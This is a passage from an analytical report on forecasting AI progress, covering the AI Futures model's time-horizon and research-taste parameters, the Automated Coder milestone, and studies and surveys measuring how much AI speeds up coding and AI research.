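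The infinity argument also doesn't show when the horizon becomes infinite, which depends on d. To choose a value, Lifland first wrote down how hard he thought various increases in horizon would be, without looking at the values of d they implied. He then picked the value that best matched these judgements, giving a little weight to the fit with past data. The past data do little to determine d. Time horizons have grown faster since 2024, as a value below 1 would predict, but Kokotajlo leans towards another explanation, because progress on other benchmarks sped up too and companies were rapidly expanding reinforcement learning at the time, which they cannot continue at the same pace. For horizons of years and decades, d is therefore defined only inside the model.

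Lifland expects METR's fitted curves to become flatter as AI improves at long tasks, before the horizon becomes infinite. He said in the interview that this did not seem to be happening yet.

### The horizon an Automated Coder needs

An AI reaches the Automated Coder milestone if a present-day AI project could remove all its human coders, run the AI on 5% of its compute, and progress as fast as it would with human coders who had no AI help. A company could in principle test this. The definition does not include a time horizon, so the forecasters have to judge which horizon corresponds to the milestone.

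Forecasters' estimates of the required time horizon differ by a factor of about a thousand. For the superhuman coder in the *AI 2027* timelines model, a more demanding milestone, one author chose 10 years and another chose 1.5 months. For the Automated Coder, Lifland later chose about 130 years. Kwa called even three years "complete overkill" for automating enough coding that experiments and research taste become the bottleneck. Another of the project's forecasters agreed with him that 125 years was too high and set his own value lower. A commenter defended the high figure as an allowance for tacit knowledge, the unwritten understanding that people build up over years in a job. On that account, the 130 years no longer describe the length of any project and are instead a margin for what METR's tasks leave out.

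How much this disagreement matters depends on d. The table below shows how many orders of magnitude of effective compute would be needed to go from a one-hour horizon to each longer horizon. It uses Whitfill and colleagues' estimate for the first doubling and counts 2,000 working hours per year.

| d | 1.5 months | 8 years | 131 years | Infinite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2.8 | 3.2 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
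| 0.9 | 3.8 | 5.1 | 5.6 | 6.6 |
| 1 | 5.3 | 9.3 | 11.9 | never |
| 1.1 | 7.6 | 18.5 | 30.2 | never |

If effective compute grew tenfold per year, these figures would also be the number of years. Raising the required horizon from 1.5 months to 131 years would then delay the Automated Coder by about six months if d is 0.8, and by more than six years if d is 1. For the 131-year horizon, changing d from 0.8 to 1 would add almost nine years.

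The full model is similarly sensitive to d. Kwa found that changing d could move the Automated Coder milestone from 2028 to 2049, and METR published his view that time horizon is "too poorly defined to nail down this parameter". With Kokotajlo's settings, changing d from his preferred value to 1 delays the milestone from 2029 to 2034. If the horizon also keeps doubling about every four months, as it has recently, the date is 2030.

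These tests hold the required horizon fixed while d changes, and Kokotajlo doubts that this is right. He thinks that if the horizon never becomes infinite, "time horizon" must mean something other than what he takes it to mean, and an Automated Coder might then need a horizon of a different length. This is a problem with the first of Romer's links, between the word and the symbol, because the meaning of "time horizon" changes with the value of another parameter.

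The training requirement at the end of the chain is defined only inside the model. It combines a measured trend with a simulated history, a curve shaped by intuition and an end point chosen by judgement. It also affects more than one date, because the model's developers set the share of coding tasks that AI can do to 100% at this level of effective compute. They choose the rest of the automation curve to match their estimate of how much AI speeds up coding today. In one test by Kwa, raising d from 0.90 to 1.00 lengthened the time between the Automated Coder and superintelligence from 2.7 years to more than four. A developer attributed this mainly to the Automated Coder arriving later, when companies' compute is growing more slowly.

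The developer also wrote that the time horizon only sets this requirement in the model, and that biological anchors could set it instead. He wanted to use several methods but ran out of time before the launch. Kokotajlo would prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up coding, if researchers had run a good study of it every six months for the past few years. He would still have to guess how fast coding must become before AI also shows good research taste, but he trusts that guess more than any particular time horizon.

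## How much AI speeds up AI research

The coding speedup that Kokotajlo would prefer to extrapolate is part of a broader quantity, which was already an input to *AI 2027*. To forecast how long AI would take to get from one milestone to the next, its authors made two estimates, which *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* describes. The first was the human-only time, meaning how long the step would take if only the current human workforce did the software research. The second was the AI R&D progress multiplier, the factor by which automation speeds up that research. If the multiplier is constant,

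calendar time = human-only time / progress multiplier

A step that would take humans alone four years takes about ten months at a multiplier of 5. In the model, the multiplier rises as AI improves. If it rose from 5 to 25 during the step, growing by the same percentage with each unit of work completed, the step would take about five months.

Both estimates compare actual research with research done without AI. Human-only time is how long the project would take without AI, and the multiplier is the actual rate of progress divided by the rate without AI. No leading company does its research without AI, so the research speedup is defined by comparison with a hypothetical case.

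A forecaster could instead compare progress with the past. In METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), a pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute, 8 experts and 10 "superforecasters" estimated the chance that AI progress would become more than three times as fast, so that every year would bring as much improvement as the previous three years had. Anyone with a consistent measure of capability could check such a forecast. But the past had fewer chips and researchers as well as weaker AI, so a threefold acceleration by this definition need not come from AI's help.

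### Five quantities called speedup

Studies and forecasts use "speedup", "uplift" and "productivity" for at least five quantities.

| Quantity | What "2×" means |
|---|---|
| Time saved on a task | A developer finishes the same task in half the time |
| Output per developer | A developer produces twice as many code changes or releases |
| Parallel coding labour | AI helps as much as doubling the number of coders |
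| Serial coding labour | AI helps as much as making every coder work twice as fast |
| Rate of software progress | Software efficiency grows twice as fast as it would without AI |

Only the last of these is the progress multiplier in *AI 2027*. Parallel labour helps less than serial labour because some work has to happen in order, so ten people cannot finish a one-day job in a tenth of a day. In the AI Futures Model, doubling the number of coders helps about as much as making each one 1.4 times as fast.

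Kwa's simpler timelines model for METR shows how far apart the numbers can be. With a for the labour exponent and z for the compute exponent, research output is

R = (L/(1−f))^a × C^z

where L is human labour, C is compute and f is the share of research tasks that AI has automated. Kwa put labour's share of the two exponents, a/(a+z), between 0.12 and 0.35, and their sum between 0.8 and 1. The midpoints are 0.235 and 0.9, so a is about 0.21.

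Suppose AI automates half of the tasks. People can then concentrate on the other half, and L/(1−f) doubles. With compute unchanged, research output rises by a factor of 2^0.21, or about 1.16. The same AI therefore has a multiplier of 2 when measured by parallel labour and 1.16 when measured by research output. The research output multiplier is 1.07 or 1.27 at the ends of Kwa's ranges. At the midpoints, doubling research output would require about 27 times as much labour, which means automating 96% of the tasks.

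Kwa (2026) later used a different conversion, from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, which starts from serial labour:

R&D speedup = (serial labour speedup)^0.55 × (compute growth)^0.45

If doubling the number of researchers is equivalent to having the same researchers work 1.4 times as fast, the AI in the example speeds up R&D by a factor of 1.21, close to the 1.16 from Kwa's earlier equation. Mistakenly treating the doubling as serial labour gives 1.46.

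The speedup also changes over time. In the Jones law, a one-off rise in research output makes software efficiency grow faster at first, but the easier ideas run out sooner. If b, the exponent for how quickly ideas get harder to find, is 0.65 (the midpoint of Kwa's range), a lasting 1.16-fold rise in research output eventually leaves software efficiency about 25% higher than it would have been, but growing at its old rate. The *AI 2027* timelines model implicitly assumed that a permanent 2× speedup would double the growth rate forever. Its developers say they had not noticed this assumption. Correcting it and lowering the speedups before full coding automation (some of which were too high because of a bug) made their forecast for the superhuman coder about two years later.

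### Timing developers

Randomized trials give the cleanest measurements, but they measure only the time saved on a task. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), METR recruited 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years, and paid them $150 an hour. The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, which took about two hours each on average. METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on each task. Developers recorded their screens and reported how long they worked, including time spent on changes that reviewers asked for.

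Before starting, the developers in METR's study predicted that AI would cut their task time by 24%. Afterwards, they believed it had cut their time by 20%. In fact, tasks took 19% longer when METR allowed AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. The developers worked at about 0.84 times their speed without AI, but believed they had worked at 1.25 times that speed. Economics experts had predicted that AI would cut task time by 39%, and machine learning experts had predicted 38%.

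Because METR fixed the tasks before assigning which ones allowed AI, developers could not inflate the result by writing longer code or splitting their work into smaller pieces. But the setting was hard for AI. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had high standards, and the developers knew them very well. Only 44% of the developers had previously used the main AI tool, the code editor Cursor. The trial is weak evidence about how much AI speeds up staff at an AI company in 2026, but it is good evidence that people can misjudge whether AI speeds up or slows down their own work.

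METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who had also been in the first trial finished tasks in 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more). The 47 new developers took 4% less time (interval from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero effect. METR (2026) considers the data unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of the participants told METR they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made recruitment harder.

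For example, a developer might have ten tasks that each take two hours without AI. If AI cuts four of them to half an hour each and saves 5% of the time on the other six, it saves 33% of the total time. But if the developer leaves those four tasks out of the trial, the measured saving is only 5%.

The experiment had other problems. One participant completed none of the tasks METR assigned to the group without AI. Some participants ran AI agents in the background while doing something else, and found it hard to say how long each task had taken. METR thinks the true speedup was probably larger than its estimate. It also thinks these developers were faster with AI in early 2026 than a year before, but says the data are only very weak evidence of how much faster. A reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), finds speedups of 5% to 25% in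 different contexts, compared with 6% for the whole sample. The reanalysis deliberately favours high values in one estimate to explore possible selection effects.

### Counting output

Companies can measure output per developer without forbidding anyone to use AI. The unit is often the pull request, a proposed change that colleagues review before it becomes part of the software. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed 802 developers at a company with a "2x" productivity mandate. As AI came to write about 90% of pull requests, the number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early 2025 level. The number of developers who reviewed them grew only 1.5-fold, so each had about twice as much to review.

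The company coped by having people review a smaller share of pull requests. That share fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. Reversals of earlier changes, a rough sign of mistakes, rose 1.4-fold per developer, less than the 1.8-fold rise in all pull requests. So quality did not obviously collapse, although some mistakes may take longer to appear. AI-written changes that reached a human reviewer took about 20% longer to get from first review to acceptance than other changes by the same developer in the same month. This may be partly because the AI-written changes were more complex, since the comparison adjusts for size but cannot fully adjust for difficulty.

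More code also doesn't necessarily mean more finished software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) combined the public GitHub activity of more than 100,000 developers with records of their AI use. It matched developers who adopted a tool with similar ones who had not, and compared how their work changed. Commits (saved sets of code changes) rose by 40% with autocomplete, by a cumulative 140% once developers also had interactive agents, and by 180% with autonomous agents. According to MIT Sloan, projects rose by only 50% and releases by 30%. The speedup from the same tools was therefore 2.8× measured in commits, but 1.3× measured in releases.

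The gap is even wider for lines of code. Quartz (2026) reports that the latest tools increased lines of code by 741% and releases by 20%. Demirer and his co-authors also found moderately more new apps in four app marketplaces but no increase in total use. They attribute the gap to the work that people still do between writing code and releasing it. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort is 0.25, so more AI is a poor replacement for that work. Research results differ from software releases, but they also depend on steps other than writing code.

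### From code to research

Kwa used the eightfold rise in code merged per person at Anthropic to calculate how much faster its researchers work. He assumed that AI helps only with coding and that new code is as valuable per line as old code. If researchers used to spend a share w of their time coding and code output grows by a factor M, the simplest economic model gives

serial researcher speedup = M^w

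With w at 50%, the answer is √8, or about 2.8.

This hardly changes with σ, the elasticity of substitution between code and other research work, because researchers can move their time between the two. If code is of little use without more thinking and planning, they spend less time coding and put the hours they save into other work. Output can then rise eightfold only if coding has become extremely fast. If code can replace much of the other work, they spend more time coding, so a smaller gain per hour is enough to produce the same output.

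| σ | Coding speedup per hour | Time spent coding afterwards | Researcher speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23× | 17% | 2.75× |
| 1 | 8× | 50% | 2.83× |
| 2 | 4.8× | 83% | 2.91× |
| 3 | 4.2× | 95% | 3.07× |

The result depends much more on w, the share of their time that researchers spent coding. Kwa held it at 50%, roughly the median of the values that people he asked considered reasonable. The speedup would be 1.9× if the share were 30% and 4.3× if it were 70%. Kwa says a fuller analysis should vary w. Anthropic could estimate it from old calendars and code records.

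The assumption that lines of code have kept their value is also doubtful. In METR's 2025 trial, ten developers wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines on tasks where they could use AI. Dividing Anthropic's eightfold increase by a rough central estimate of 1.83 reduces it to 4.4-fold. If AI also speeds up low-stakes code more than important code, Kwa's estimate of the researcher speedup is between 1.84× and 2.08×. Some of the extra code is barely useful. Kwa's examples from METR include a web page for watching agents and a project's entire statistical method redone for a single check.

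Kwa settled on about 2.5×, but some of his METR colleagues disagree. One of them, Nate Rush, thought the real increase in code might be closer to 2.5-fold after allowing for verbose and nearly worthless code. Kwa's formula converts that to a researcher speedup of 1.6×. Another reason for caution is that lines of code on GitHub rose 8.4-fold while releases rose 20%, although those developers were not doing AI research.

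### Asking the staff

Researchers can ask people directly how their work would differ without AI. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including engineers, academics and company founders. The median estimate was that AI made their tasks 3× faster, but the medians for three questions about how much more value they produced with AI were between 1.4× and 2×. The estimates differ partly because people take on less valuable tasks that AI lets them do quickly. For example, someone who uses AI to build an unimportant dashboard in an hour instead of two days saves a lot of time but produces little value.

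One of the value questions asked how long respondents would have taken to produce last month's value without AI. Another asked how many copies of the respondent, all working without AI, the team would have to hire to replace them. The first resembles serial labour and the second parallel labour. METR expected higher answers to the second because dividing work among people is inefficient, but did not clearly find them. Respondents may not distinguish the two questions, so a modeller has no firm basis for treating an answer as serial or parallel. In Greenblatt's formula, an answer of 2× converts to an R&D speedup of 1.46 if treated as serial and about 1.21 if treated as parallel.

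The answers may also be too high. Seven people reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. METR could look at public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, reported lower gains than any other group. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and those who did may have been unusually interested in AI.

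Anthropic surveys its employees, and their answers come closer to the quantity that forecasters need. Its surveys for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 had fewer than 20 respondents each, and the one for Claude Mythos Preview was a Slack poll of 130 people. Kwa puts the median reported gain in output at 4× in March 2026. METR suspects that Anthropic's staff compare how long their present tasks would take with and without AI. That comparison counts time saved on tasks they would have skipped without AI. METR recommends asking about value, and surveying managers or people who study productivity rather than the researchers.

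### Anthropic's 2× criterion

Anthropic uses the rate of progress itself as a warning threshold. In the April 2026 system card for Mythos Preview, which reports on the model's abilities and risks, the company judged that AI's contribution was "well short of a sustained, AI-attributable doubling" of its overall pace of progress, and that AI had mainly sped up engineering rather than research judgement. Kwa notes that Anthropic has not published its method, so outsiders cannot repeat the assessment or see how close to 2× the company thinks it is. An outside review by METR, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, found inadequate support for Anthropic's earlier claim that models up to Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little catastrophic risk by automating research and development.

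The finding on the 2× threshold is still plausible. Greenblatt's formula converts Kwa's 2.8× researcher speedup into an R&D speedup of 1.77×, and Rush's lower estimate of the increase in code into one of about 1.3×. Reaching 2× would take a researcher speedup of about 3.5×. But if the 4× from the staff survey were a serial speedup, the formula would give 2.1×, and Anthropic would already have crossed its threshold. Either the survey answers overstate the serial speedup or the formula gives labour too much weight. Greenblatt clearly doubts the survey figure, since he argues in a post listed in 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* that a true fourfold gain would radically shorten his timelines.

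"AI-attributable" excludes acceleration from extra compute. Kwa calculates that if compute grew eightfold over two years while the researcher speedup reached 3.5×, progress would be about five times as fast as before when Anthropic reached its criterion. METR's pilot study defines acceleration relative to past progress, and by that definition it would have passed 3× long before then.

### Extrapolating uplift minus one

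In August 2026, the AI Futures Project made coding uplift the main basis for its Automated Coder forecast, giving it more weight than time horizon or AI company revenue. The project extrapolates the uplift minus 1, since an uplift of 1 means AI has no effect. It assumes this excess grows exponentially until the uplift reaches the level required for the Automated Coder.

Kwa's equations offer one reason to expect exponential growth. If the uplift is 1/(1−f), then

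uplift − 1 = f/(1−f)

which is the amount of automated work per unit of work left to people. When f follows an S-shaped logistic curve, this ratio grows by a constant factor each time effective compute does. Steady growth in effective compute then produces exponential growth in the excess.

Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2× today, an uplift of 20× at the Automated Coder milestone, and a doubling time of five months for the excess (uplift minus 1). The excess must grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the milestone at about May 2028. In the full model, the user sets today's uplift and doubling time, and the model calculates when AI could do every coding task. Its median uplift at that point is 32×. Kokotajlo chose 20× because AI can do some tasks less efficiently than people, which the model leaves out.

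The doubling time comes largely from two Anthropic surveys seven months apart, which gave an uplift of 1.25× for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4× for Mythos Preview. The excess over 1× grew from 0.25 to 3, which is 3.6 doublings, or about one every two months. The forecasters lengthened this to 3.5 months because Mythos Preview was ahead of the long-term trend in capability. Kokotajlo then raised his estimate to five months, partly because he deferred to Lifland and Greenblatt, who thought growth was slower.

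Two points cannot show whether growth is exponential, and these two were measured differently. The first is a median among people chosen from the 30 heaviest users of Claude Code, while the second is a geometric mean for a different sample. METR found that heavier users report larger gains, so the change of sample may have hidden some of the growth. The change of average could have shifted the figure in either direction. The first uplift is also so close to 1 that a small error in it would greatly change the estimated doubling time. If it had really been 1.1×, the excess over 1 would have doubled every 1.4 months, and if it had been 1.5×, every 2.7 months.

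The forecasters accept that employees probably exaggerate the uplift, but argue that this does not affect the doubling time unless the exaggeration has grown. That holds if people overstate the excess (uplift minus 1) by a constant factor. It fails if AI slows people down while they believe it helps, as in METR's 2025 trial. An uplift of 0.84 gives a negative excess, which can never reach 19 by doubling.

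Other evidence suggests slower growth. METR's respondents put their gain in value at 1.3× in March 2025 and 2× in March 2026, so the excess over 1× doubled about every seven months. They expected 2.5× by March 2027, which implies a doubling time of about 20 months. Kwa's parameters for the automation of all AI research imply a doubling time of 5 to 14 months. With a seven-month doubling time and Kokotajlo's other estimates, the Automated Coder arrives in early 2029. The date also depends on today's uplift. With a five-month doubling time, an uplift of 4× today gives late 2027, and 1.04×, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly a lower bound, gives spring 2030.

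The method is less sensitive than time horizon to guesses about distant tasks, but it still needs an end point that nobody has observed. A commenter on the August post asked why the speedup of human coders should indicate when a company could do without them. The model links the two through an automation curve that, by assumption, rises past 100%, so the last few tasks become automatable on the same schedule as the earlier ones. If AI kept needing human supervision for a small share of tasks, the uplift could pass 20× before a company could do without its coders.

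Forecasts based on uplift, revenue and time horizon were similar, which Kokotajlo sees as a reason to be slightly more confident. The forecasters say they tried not to look at the results while choosing parameters, though Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's results. They admit they may have unconsciously favoured their existing views.

### An experiment on the variable itself

To measure the progress multiplier directly, a company would have to do some of its research without AI. It could proceed as follows:

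1. Form research teams with similar experience, and give each the same compute for experiments.
2. Choose half of the teams at random to work without AI for six months, including for planning and reviewing code.
3. Keep the teams from sharing results, since ideas found with AI would also help the teams without it.
4. Have a separate group train models with each team's methods and find how much less compute they need than at the start to reach the same performance.
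5. Divide the average growth rate of software efficiency in the teams with AI by that in the teams without it.

The result would be a measured multiplier for that company and period. It would probably be somewhat too low, because the teams without AI would still use software that AI had helped to write. Six months may also be too short for better choices of research direction to produce results.

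The smaller the effect, the more teams the experiment needs and the more it costs. Suppose that teams' rates of progress normally vary by about 40%, and that the company wants an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level. If AI doubles the rate, about six teams in each group are enough. If AI raises the rate by only 16%, as in the example with half of the tasks automated, the company needs about 115 teams in each group, or more than 1,100 researchers in teams of five. Half of them would spend six months without AI while competitors kept using it. By comparison, METR paid the developers in its 2025 trial only about $74,000, for 246 tasks of two hours each.

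METR expects such trials to become more expensive as AI improves, since the work without AI takes relatively longer. It is considering shorter experiments, better-paid experiments, fixed tasks, and assigning AI access by person rather than by task. All of these would still measure developers' work, not research progress. METR also suggests asking people how much they would accept to give up AI for a month, then taking it away from some of them. In its 2026 survey, where nobody risked losing access, the median respondent said they would give up 29% of a month's salary to keep it.

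## Research taste

Most of the evidence on speedups concerns coding, but a project whose AI writes all the code still needs research taste to decide what to try and to learn from the results. A project with better taste needs fewer experiments to make the same progress.

*TastyBench*, a 2025 attempt by Parv Mahajan and colleagues to test language models for research taste, divides taste into two parts. Strategic taste is choosing problems, including noticing when an odd result deserves a closer look. Tactical taste is designing experiments that distinguish between hypotheses and interpreting the results. Forecasters use a single number for both, but the best measurement so far covers only tactical taste.

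### Why taste takes over from coding

In the AI Futures Model, research effort is R = T × X, where T is taste and X is the rate at which the project gets experiments done. Faster coding raises X only up to a ceiling set by experiment compute. The forecasters are very unsure where that ceiling is, and their 90% interval for the pace of research with unlimited coding labour runs from 2 to 201. Because taste multiplies X, doubling T doubles research effort even when a project has reached the ceiling and better coding adds nothing.

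For this reason, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* treats taste as the main driver of progress after the Automated Coder. Its next milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher, is an AI whose taste matches the best human researcher's. Davidson and Houlden had instead started from past gains in software efficiency and expressed them as a number of extra parallel workers. The AI Futures forecasters consider taste a much more natural unit because they expect any software-driven explosion to come mainly from choosing experiments better.

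### A scale for taste

The model gives the median human researcher a taste of 1 and a researcher at the 99.9th percentile, 3.1 standard deviations above the median, a taste of 3.70. It assumes that human taste is lognormal, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve. Each standard deviation then multiplies taste by the same factor. For someone z standard deviations above the median,

T = 3.70^(z/3.1)

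which comes to about 1.5 times as much taste per standard deviation.

AI gets a place on the same scale. Its z rises linearly with the logarithm of effective compute E:

z = slope × log10(E) + constant

The AI replaces every researcher whose taste is worse than its own, and the project's taste is the mean taste of the resulting group. The table shows how this works if the mean counts the AI's taste once for each researcher it replaces.

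| AI's position | AI's taste | Project's taste |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | none | 1.09 |
| 1 standard deviation below the median | 0.66 | 1.11 |
| Median researcher | 1.00 | 1.23 |
| 1 above | 1.53 | 1.59 |
| 2 above | 2.33 | 2.34 |
| 3.1 above (99.9th percentile) | 3.70 | 3.70 |
| 9.3 above | 51 | 51 |

AI has little effect on the project's research taste at first, because it replaces only the weakest researchers. The project's taste improves by 10% when the AI's taste rises from one standard deviation below the median to the median, and by 47% when the AI's taste rises from one standard deviation above the median to two.

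The last row is the model's Superintelligent AI Researcher, whose lead over the best human is twice the best human's lead over the median. If the best human is at the 99.9th percentile, the AI researcher is 3.1 + 6.2 = 9.3 standard deviations above the median, and its taste is 3.70 cubed.

### When taste alone is enough

Better taste speeds up research, which raises effective compute, which improves taste again. *On the Possibility of a Tastularity*, an earlier discussion of the idea, asks whether each doubling of taste might take less time than the one before. The AI Futures forecasters call this a taste-only singularity, in which progress accelerates after AI has taken over all the research, without further help from coding or extra compute.

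With training compute and X fixed, the growth rate of software efficiency S is proportional to S^(m−b), where m is the number of doublings of taste that each doubling of effective compute brings, and b expresses how quickly ideas get harder to find. Taste doubles each time S grows by a factor of 2^(1/m). Over that interval the growth rate of S changes by a factor of 2^((m−b)/m), so the next doubling of taste takes

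2^(b/m − 1)

times as long. Doublings get faster if m is larger than b and slower if it is smaller.

The forecasters calculate that each doubling in their median case takes 2^((0.315/0.248) − 1), or about 1.2, times as long as the last. This corresponds to b = 0.315 and m = 0.248, so software efficiency has to grow about 16-fold for taste to double. The median case has no singularity, but 38% of the simulations do. In 17% of the simulations, the doublings shorten at least as fast as in the *AI 2027* takeoff model, where each takes about 0.7 times as long as the one before.

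Suppose the first doubling after AI matches the best human takes six months. Reaching the Superintelligent AI Researcher from there requires about 3.8 doublings, which take 30 months if each takes 20% longer than the last, and 15 months if each takes 30% less time. These figures leave out growth in compute, which shortens both times, and the full model's upper limit on taste. Many of the simulations without a singularity still reach superintelligence, and the median simulation takes five years to get there from the Automated Coder.

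### Sources for the spread and the slope

m combines the spread of human research taste with the rate at which AI's taste improves as effective compute grows. With a spread of 3.70, an m of 0.248 means AI gains about 1.35 standard deviations of taste for each tenfold increase in effective compute. At that rate, AI rises from the level of the median researcher to the 99.9th percentile over 2.3 orders of magnitude of effective compute.

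Small changes in either input would reverse the median result. If the researcher at the 99.9th percentile were 5.3 times as good as the median researcher, instead of 3.7 times, m would equal b and the doublings would stop getting longer. A slope of 1.72 standard deviations per tenfold increase would have the same effect.

The forecasters' data on the spread of research taste come from a survey with 12 respondents. One of the model's makers used it to check the assumption that taste is lognormally distributed, which implies that each standard deviation multiplies taste by the same factor anywhere in the human range. He divided the taste gained per standard deviation between the 90th percentile and the top by the taste gained per standard deviation between the median and the top. The respondents' median ratio was 1.01 if the top researcher is the best of 1,000, and 0.95 if the best of 100.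 Both are close to the ratio of 1 expected under the assumption, though he advised readers to take the survey "with a huge grain of salt".

The respondents also had to imagine the comparison that defines the spread. Top researchers tend to have better colleagues and more compute, so few people have seen what happens when a median researcher and an excellent one choose experiments under the same conditions. The value given for the spread is therefore based on the respondents' opinions.

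The slope is a proxy, estimated from how quickly AI moved through the human range on a variety of other metrics. Using it assumes that AI will go from ordinary to outstanding research taste about as fast, per unit of effective compute, as it did for other skills. But developers could train AI on many of those skills with quick, clear feedback, while it may take months to learn whether a research direction is good. The forecasters attribute most of the difference between the new takeoff model's cautious median and the more explosive *AI 2027* result to this slope, and Kwa lists it among the inputs that most affect the time from Automated Coder to superintelligence.

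### Beyond the human range

Kwa doubts that the scale means anything far above the level of the best people. Nine standard deviations above the median corresponds to a taste of about 45, which he rounds to 50, and he wrote that he had no idea whether someone at that level could find research ideas 50 times as good. There are no human data on this, because under a bell curve nobody in any real population would be expected to be that far above the median.

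The reply was that limits on taste make its growth slower than exponential in the full model, and that the exponential form is a good approximation around the human range. This answers the worry that taste grows without bound, but it isn't evidence for any particular value of taste between the best human's and the limit. The model's takeoff happens in that range, where taste is defined only inside the model.

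He also questioned the averaging, since the best 0.3% of researchers probably contribute more than 0.3% × 3.7 to a laboratory's total by setting directions for everyone else. The developers had planned to replace the mean with another formula but ran out of time. A more accurate version would have to track how much compute each person and each AI gets for experiments. The current version also ignores the possibility that people and AI have complementary taste.

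The formula affects when AI starts to improve the project. Under the mean, an AI with median taste improves the project by 12%. If a few leaders make all the important decisions, an AI adds almost nothing until its taste approaches theirs.

Kwa also pointed out that a superhuman researcher might learn to run each experiment with less compute, and he was not sure this could be distinguished from better taste. He suggested that coding and taste might even be two ends of one range, from small tasks to large ones. If so, an AI would start automating taste before it finished automating coding, and the model's stages would overlap more than its milestones imply.

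Another commenter described taste as a stock of experience that loses value as the field moves on. On that view, T depends on both the AI's effective compute and how many recent experiments it has learned from. Fixed compute for experiments would then limit taste, making the taste-only singularity harder to reach.

### Agreement with other researchers

The easiest way to test research taste is to ask experts to compare proposals. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton) had ten AI safety researchers score proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, then tested whether other models could pick the proposal a researcher preferred. Experienced researchers agreed with these preferences 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and every other model's score was indistinguishable from chance.

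The benchmark contains only 92 pairs, which Baig and colleagues selected because a researcher was confident and saw a large difference in quality. Before discussion and selection, researchers agreed with one another 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Using recordings of the discussions, Baig and colleagues attribute 23% of the disagreements to different expectations about what would work and 21% to different views of what matters. Running the experiments could settle disagreements about what works, but nobody ran them, so the benchmark measures agreement with the researchers' judgments rather than the value of an experiment.

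Opinions of an idea can change once someone carries it out. Chenglei Si and colleagues first had language researchers blind-review ideas from people and from a language model, then compared the outcomes when researchers executed ideas of both kinds. *rTaste* (2026) cites their work as evidence that judgments of a proposal may not hold after it is executed. Only the study of executed ideas comes close to measuring the T in the model, and it still relies on reviewers to judge the finished work.

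Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, used published research as the standard instead of a panel of judges. They gave six language models the literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of the models' proposals with what the same fields published in 2026. The models reached 26% of the human level at matching the papers that researchers cited and 18% at matching their ideas. The models chose the tasks and methods that researchers went on to pursue, but seldom the same concrete approaches.

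This score also measures agreement with people's choices. An AI gets no credit for an excellent idea that nobody published in 2026, but full credit for a fashionable one that led nowhere. A low score therefore shows that AI chooses differently from people, which could mean that it chooses worse.

### Open-ended research by agents

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested the whole research process. They gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to the NeurIPS conference but not yet made public. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 for model use and additional GPU credits to find an answer and write a paper. The original papers' authors then graded the agent's papers as conference reviewers would.

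The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. Many of the faults were failures of taste. The agents proposed directions much like those of the original authors, then discarded them based on tests on small, hand-picked or synthetic datasets. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and made no fundamental changes of direction after that. When automated reviewers criticized the design of the research, the agents added caveats instead of fixing it. They also left more than half of the model budget unspent. When GPT-5.6 Sol attempted one of the questions with different agent software, nearly all of these failures recurred.

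The scores are again judges' opinions, and the judges knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. But they had spent months on the same questions and were grading finished work, so their opinions are better evidence than reactions to a proposal. The study can't provide a value for T, because a score of 2 out of 6 doesn't show how many experiments the agent wasted, and there are only two papers.

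### Predicting which experiment will work

A researcher who can predict an experiment's result doesn't need to use compute to run it. Predictions are also easier to grade than the quality of ideas, because graders can compare them with the experiment's result.

*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) trains small language models to predict which of two ideas will score better on a given benchmark. It uses 11,488 pairs of ideas with known results from 724 leaderboards. *rTaste* has agents propose five inexpensive experiments, then forecast and rank their outcomes before running any. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol proposed most of the experiments that went beyond the starting paper and had no obvious answer. Simulating a whole research team did not produce measurably better proposals than simulating a single researcher.

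Both studies test more than agreement because they check predictions against real outcomes, although *rTaste* relies on three language models to audit the results. But accuracy doesn't measure value per experiment either. A model could predict every result correctly while proposing only dull experiments. It could also pick the winner of each pair and still miss the rare idea that matters.

Predicting an experiment's numerical score is harder than picking a winner. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) asked models to predict the results of 1,173 experiments from four research tasks, given the earlier experiments in the same run. Always predicting the previous score gives an average error of 0.61, on a scale that adjusts for how much scores usually change. Repeating 24 experiments nine times each showed that chance alone accounts for an error of at least 0.21. The models have closed about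 half of the gap between these two errors, and on the current trend would close 90% of it by October 2030.

### Compute saved per result

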